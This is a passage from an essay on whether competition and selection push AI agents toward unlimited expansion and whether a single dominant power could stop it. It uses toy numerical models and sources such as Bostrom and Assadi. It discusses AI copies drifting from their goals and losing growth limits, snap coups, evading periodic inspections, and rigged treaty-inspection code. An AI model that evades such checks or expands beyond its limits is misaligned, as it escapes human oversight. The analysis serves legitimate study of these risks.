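Exact copying avoids the problem only while the old design is good enough. If rivals adopt faster designs, the warehouse AI has to choose between falling behind and trusting a new system it may not fully understand.

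Suppose two lineages of AIs each start with one unit of resources. One checks every successor carefully and grows by 8% each generation. The other does no checking and grows by 10%, but 5% of its successors lose the original goal each generation.

| | Resources after 50 generations | Resources still serving the original goal |
|---|---|---|
| Checks successors | 47 | 47 |
| Does not check | 117 | 9 |

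The original goal does much better in the careful lineage, but the careless lineage holds most of the resources. An agent satisfied with any powerful successor would value all 117 units. Competition can therefore favour values that are easy to pass on, including a general wish to have powerful descendants. The careless lineage also ends up with more varied goals, which gives selection more to act on.

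Checking whether successors keep the original goal isn't always worthwhile, even for an agent that cares only about that goal. If only 1% of unchecked successors lost the goal in each generation, the lineage that doesn't check would have 71 units serving the goal after 50 generations, more than the lineage that does. An agent should check if checking would slow the growth of units serving its goal less than drift would. Radically new designs are likely to increase both effects, because they are harder to predict and inspect.

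One advantage of staying small is that an AI makes few copies of itself, so it has few chances to lose its limit on growth. Suppose one copy in 10,000 loses the limit. An AI that runs a single warehouse and replaces itself 50 times has about a 0.5% chance of losing it. If a thousand such AIs each replace themselves 50 times, the chance that at least one loses the limit is over 99%, and that one can then multiply. A developer who sells a limited AI to a thousand satisfied owners could therefore create an expanding rival to the other 999 AIs.

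## Whether a single dominant power would end the pressure to expand

If one of those thousand warehouse AIs lost its limit and began to multiply, an authority with power over every operator could find it and shut it down. The other 999 would then not need to expand to keep up. A singleton, with its one decision-making agency at the top, would have that power.

Bostrom gave a broader reason for wanting such an authority in *The Future of Human Evolution* (2004), where he imagines minds that run on computers and describes two outcomes that could come about without anyone wanting them. In one, these minds hand over more and more of their thinking to specialised programs that do it better, until an advanced economy contains nobody who is conscious. In the other, the minds that survive do nothing but work, because those that spend time on humour, art or friendship get less done. Humans may have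 kept such activities partly because they use them to display talent, but future minds might find more efficient ways to prove their abilities.

Suppose two types of digital worker start out equally common. Both earn enough to grow by 20% a year, but one type spends a tenth of its earnings on music and so grows by 18%. After 200 years, the music lovers are about 3% of the population. If a government took a tenth of the other type's earnings and spent it on concerts, both types would grow by 18% and the mix would stop changing. If only one country did this, its workers would multiply more slowly than untaxed workers abroad. Bostrom therefore sees one advantage of a singleton, a single dominant power, as its ability to deliberately change the fitness function, the rule that determines which types multiply.

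The tax protects music but doesn't stop expansion, since both types still grow by 18% a year. The growth would stop only if the government wanted to stop it.

### What a singleton leaves in place

A secure singleton has no arms race to win and no competitor to beat into space, so it loses its strategic reasons for expanding, but its own goals don't change. If a warehouse AI that wants to move as many parcels as possible became a singleton, it could build more warehouses with the resources it had used to fight competitors. It might eventually control more than a group of rivals would have, because it could expand at the least wasteful pace, whereas the colonists Hanson describes are racing each other and give up nearly everything for speed.

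Expansion could also take very little energy. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) estimates that about ten billion galaxies are within reach. Accelerating a one-kilogram probe towards each of them to 99% of the speed of light would take less than a minute of the Sun's output. Even a mild preference for more resources could then be enough to motivate expansion. A singleton with a bounded goal has less reason to launch the probes, but like the lone agents considered earlier, it may do so if they would make it safer and use almost none of its resources.

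Central authority doesn't in itself require growth. Bostrom warns against assuming that a singleton would behave like a large human bureaucracy, which tends to expand its own powers. It could be a superintelligent machine that enforces a few security rules and otherwise goes unnoticed. It could also be a moral code under which agents favour others who follow it, if enough agents adopted the code and could monitor one another. Chassang's farms are a small example, since they refuse to trade with rule-breakers. They lose to selfish farms in the long run if constitutions keep mutating, so a singleton of this kind might not last.

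### Who wins the contest

The struggle to become the single dominant power may favour contenders that want to expand. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* describes how countries that take shortcuts on safety, or seize newly valuable resources first, could pull ahead of more careful ones. It treats this as a selection effect in favour of "the least morally conscientious actors". Careful countries may also respond strategically by lowering their own standards to keep up.

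How much this matters depends on the length of the race. Suppose nine of ten AI developers put half their effort into safety and the tenth puts all of its effort into winning. If the chance of winning is proportional to effort spent on the race, the tenth developer has an 18% chance instead of 10%. If the race has three stages, and the extra effort doubles the odds at each, its chance is 47%. This effect is much weaker than in the leasing example, where the odds doubled every year for ten years, but the winner of this race may never have to compete again.

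A head start may also decide the race. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* gives an example in which two economies follow the same accelerating path, with size e^(t²) at time t, but one is one unit of time ahead. The leader is about 20 times as large as the other at t = 1 and about 150 times as large at t = 2. The winner could therefore be whoever began a little earlier, whatever its values. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) points out that the first actor to build a superintelligence could use it to stop every other AI programme by force, which would make the lead permanent.

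Contenders for dominance also select themselves, because a leader who is content with one country is less likely to try to rule them all. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* attributes the fights among would-be Roman emperors, medieval kings and modern dictators to an instinct for dominance, which it expects AI to lack. This is not very reassuring if the AI obeys a person who has the instinct. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* warns of "snap coups", in which whoever controls a superintelligent system uses it to overthrow the existing political or military authority.

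Still, becoming dominant doesn't prove that an agent wants to expand. An AI that cares only about its warehouse might defeat its rivals because it feared them. Once it had won, it could give back what it didn't need.

### Competition inside a singleton

A world with one ruler can still contain millions of agents that compete for budgets, staff and computing power. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) notes that developers, consumers and regulators exert selection pressure when they decide which models to use, ban or copy. A single ruler would make similar decisions. If it gave larger budgets to the departments that reported the most success, departments that exaggerated their achievements or took over their neighbours' work could grow at the expense of the rest. Carlsmith asks whether a controlled system would have to shut down selection at every level, and doubts that anyone knows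 what that would mean.

The designer who reset her warehouse AIs could lose customers to a competitor whose systems grew faster. A singleton could reset its AIs without that risk, because its subjects have nowhere else to go. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* suggests that a regime could save a copy of a perfectly loyal AI and keep replacing its workforce with fresh copies. This would stop unwanted traits from building up.

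Resets have to happen often enough to remove drifted copies faster than they multiply. Suppose some copies lose their limit on growth, and each inspection catches 95% of them. The remaining 5% will spread if they multiply more than twentyfold before the next inspection, and dwindle if they multiply less. Resetting a copy also erases what it had learned, so a singleton that resets everything may become safe from drift but unable to improve.

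Distance would make a singleton's colonies harder to control. If a colony 1,000 light years away changed its goals, any response from Earth would take at least 2,000 years to arrive. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* suggests that star systems may be easier to defend than to attack. This would protect colonies from outside aggressors, but also from the singleton if they rebelled. The singleton was secure because it had no rivals, and expansion could create some. A cautious singleton might therefore stay at home, or send out only machines whose goals it could trust for thousands of years.

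### Rivals from elsewhere

A single power that rules everything it knows about may still worry about aliens. At Carlsmith's talk, a questioner asked whether a civilization that had restrained itself to preserve goodness would lose to a more power-hungry one from another star. Carlsmith agreed that it would lose or get caught in a wasteful arms race if it met a mature, power-hungry civilization. He doubts there is one within reach, because he thinks the simplest explanation for why we see no sign of aliens is that life is very rare.

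A small chance that a rival will appear can be enough to cause expansion when resources are easy to acquire. In the contest model used earlier, suppose a singleton has holdings worth 100 and sees a 1% chance that a rival will arrive with 25 units of force. If each unit of defence uses resources worth 1, the singleton should build none. If each unit uses resources worth 0.01, its best choice is to build 25, as a strategic response to a rival that will probably never come and may not exist.

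This worry needn't last forever. Bostrom points out that many singletons could coexist if they were too far apart to affect one another, and the expansion of the universe will eventually isolate groups of galaxies in this way. But that is tens of billions of years away, and a singleton that expected it might try to collect as much as it could first.

### Three ways to stop competition from deciding

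Competition could also be checked without a singleton. In *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?*, Assadi uses the term "evolutionary future" for one in which competition takes the world in a direction that almost nobody would have chosen. He gives three conditions, any of which might prevent it. A world government could ban practices that give an advantage but that people don't want. Several powers could enforce such a ban together through strong multilateral coordination. A strong defensive advantage could let each power ignore what the others do.

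None of the three guarantees success. A world government might last a million years and then break up, leaving competition to shape nearly all the time that remains. It would also have to be able to police space, which Assadi calls "its own can of worms" in Hear This Idea's *Guive Assadi on Whether Humanity Will Choose Its Future*. His claim is that if all three conditions are absent, nothing else can prevent an evolutionary future. The probability of such a future is then at least

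P(no world government) × P(no strong coordination, given no world government) × P(no strong defensive advantage, given neither).

The figures in this table are invented to show how the calculation works.

| Invented beliefs | No world government | No strong coordination, given that | No defensive advantage, given both | Lower bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pessimist | 90% | 80% | 60% | 43% |
| Moderate | 70% | 60% | 50% | 21% |
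| Optimist | 40% | 30% | 20% | 2.4% |

These results assume that humanity neither dies out nor loses control to AI first. If the moderate puts the chance of either happening at 20%, the bound falls from 21% to about 17%. Assadi wants to show that someone needs very confident beliefs to dismiss an evolutionary future. But the optimist isn't especially confident about any one condition and still gets a low figure, because all three have to fail. The probability could also be much higher than a low bound, since a world government might exist and fail to use its power.

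The calculation depends most on the assumption that competition decides the outcome whenever the three conditions are absent. If the moderate thinks this is only 70% likely, the bound falls from 21% to about 15%. The assumption is open to some doubt because the world has no government today, yet many practices survive that seem to be a competitive disadvantage. Assadi points to countries that restrict nuclear power more heavily than fossil fuels, although nuclear is generally safer. But he argues that this freedom may be temporary. People can afford such choices because they live far above subsistence, and technology changes too fast for selection to settle on the best institutions. If growth eventually slows while populations keep rising, both protections could disappear.

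Avoiding an evolutionary future does not necessarily prevent expansion. A world government could decide, after careful thought, to settle every galaxy it can reach. A defensive advantage protects what agents already hold, but it does not stop the fastest of them from claiming all the space that is still empty.

### Farmers and foragers

Assadi's main historical example is the rise of farming. Farmers got more food from an area of land than hunter-gatherers did, so they could support larger populations and tended to win when the two groups fought over territory. Over thousands of years, foragers moved away, died or took up farming themselves. Yet early farmers were more malnourished and diseased than foragers. Jared Diamond called farming "the worst mistake in the history of the human race", but Assadi answers that it wasn't really a mistake, because nobody chose it. The change may have been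 too slow for anyone to notice. If the number of farmers grew 0.1% a year faster than the number of foragers, the ratio of farmers to foragers would have doubled about every 700 years.

This account involves both strategic response, as when a band starts planting because the village next door has become too big to fight, and selection, as when farmers drive a band off its land. Genetic evidence can help distinguish them. If foragers copied their neighbours, crops could spread without the farmers' genes, but if farming families moved in, the crops and genes would spread together. Assadi cites a 1991 study by Sokal and colleagues, which found genetic evidence that farming spread through Europe as farmers moved. That supports replacement, though it doesn't establish that the farmers took the land by force, since growing families could also have settled land that few people were using.

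The evidence about what people wanted is weaker. Skeletons can show that farmers were less healthy, but a family might accept a worse diet in return for a store of grain. Assadi concedes in the interview that no memoirs survive from people who took up farming reluctantly, and that farming may have been better. Farming is a plausible example of competition spreading a way of life across the world, but it is less convincing as proof that almost nobody would have chosen the result.

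Some foragers escaped the pressure for a long time. Farmers couldn't reach the most remote islands until ocean navigation improved, and Assadi suggests that the sea protected people such as the Andamanese in the Indian Ocean until then. This defensive advantage didn't depend on a treaty or a ruler.

### The costs of central control

A bad singleton would be much harder to escape than a bad state. Bostrom notes that people can leave a badly run country, other countries may intervene, its citizens can see from other countries' example that something better is possible, and inventions made elsewhere eventually reach it. Under a singleton, there would be no outside society to provide any of this.

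Suppose each of ten states has a 10% chance of becoming oppressive, and a singleton has the same chance. The expected share of people living under oppression is 10% either way. But if outside influence gives each oppressive state a 5% chance of reform every year, fewer than one in ten of them will still be oppressive after 50 years. A singleton has no outsiders to influence it. The ten states lose this advantage if they all become oppressive, because nobody outside is left to help. That could happen if competition rewards oppression, perhaps because oppressed workers are cheaper.

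Advanced AI might make oppression last longer. Today's dictators rely on soldiers and officials who can desert them. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* describes how loyal automated armies and bureaucracies would remove that check, while AI surveillance and lie detection could expose opponents. The economist Bryan Caplan, whom Assadi quotes, feared that a global totalitarian state could stagnate without falling behind anyone. Stagnation might even help it survive, because banning all change is easier than working out which changes threaten the regime.

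Even a well-meaning singleton could make a mistake that nobody corrects. *Solipsistic Superintelligence is Unlikely to be Cooperative* (2026) calls a lone aligned optimizer a single point of failure, because there is no backup if its goals are slightly wrong or conditions change. Hanson has suggested that a world government might "rot", as organisms and legal systems do, because no competitor would punish its declining performance. Bostrom's remedy is for a good singleton to maintain a variety of societies within itself. These would provide examples to learn from but also bring back some of the competition that the singleton was meant to control.

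Carlsmith finds both sides of this choice frightening. Preventing agents with locust-like values from winning might require limits on reproduction, technology and settlement in space, which he compares to the myth of Cronus, who ate his children so that none could overthrow him. He still thinks the best futures would require constraining competition a good deal. The case for a singleton is strongest where competition would do permanent damage, such as a race to burn the resources of space, and much weaker where mistakes can be reversed. An authority that banned only permanently damaging competition would avoid some of the dangers, but it would still need enough power to enforce the ban, and it could misuse that power.

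### Restraint without a ruler

Groups sometimes restrain themselves without anyone in charge. In the 1970s, the fishers of Alanya in Turkey agreed to limit the number of licences and divided their waters into numbered spots. Each fisher drew lots for a starting spot and moved over by one every day. Anyone who took the wrong spot had to face the fisher whose turn it was, so the fishers enforced the rules themselves. The political scientist Elinor Ostrom used the case to show that people can protect a shared resource without a state to police them. Governments also agreed to limit the chemicals that were destroying the ozone layer, although no world government could have forced them to.

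A coalition of independent powers could restrain expansion in a similar way, as long as no single power outweighs all the others combined. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* suggests that if international law clearly prohibited one country from seizing the resources of space, others would be more likely to intervene while they still could. The time they have depends on how much faster the leader grows than they do. If a country with 15% of the world's resources doubled its resources relative to everyone else's each year, it would outweigh all the others combined in about two and a half years. If its resources grew by 10% a year relative to everyone else's, this would take about 18 years.

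Assadi hopes technology will make agreements easier to enforce. Countries could deposit money that they would lose if they cheated, or jointly build "treaty bots" to police a deal. But partners in such a project may try to sabotage it. In 2015, the Underhanded C Contest asked programmers to write inspection software that looked honest but let one side cheat on an imaginary nuclear disarmament treaty. The winning program could accept an object with very little fissile material as a real warhead, so a state could get credit for dismantling fakes while it kept its weapons.

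Agreement would also be easier if the powers wanted the same things or had less to gain by fighting. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* predicts only very limited agreement on values. Wealth may help more, at least among humans, because most people gain less from each extra dollar as they get richer, so a rich person has little reason to risk everything to double their fortune. Assadi cautions that this is a fact about human psychology, which may change. An AI that wants as many parcels moved as possible might value the billionth parcel as much as the first, so growing richer would not make it more willing to compromise.

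*Solipsistic Superintelligence is Unlikely to be Cooperative* argues that the way people deploy AI systems does not meet several of the conditions under which competition favours cooperation, such as repeated dealings with partners that agents can identify. Coalitions of AIs would therefore need lasting identities, records of past conduct and some means of punishment, and competition cannot be relied on to supply any of these.

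A coalition that could always stop any member from expanding would come close to being a singleton. Assadi finds the boundary unclear even for the United States under its first constitution, the Articles of Confederation, when the states kept much of their independence. A coalition differs from a singleton in that its members can still refuse. If a hundred warehouse AIs can jointly stop any one of them from buying a second building, but each keeps its own trucks and can leave, an abusive majority can't easily rule the rest. However, the AI that wants the second building could also leave.
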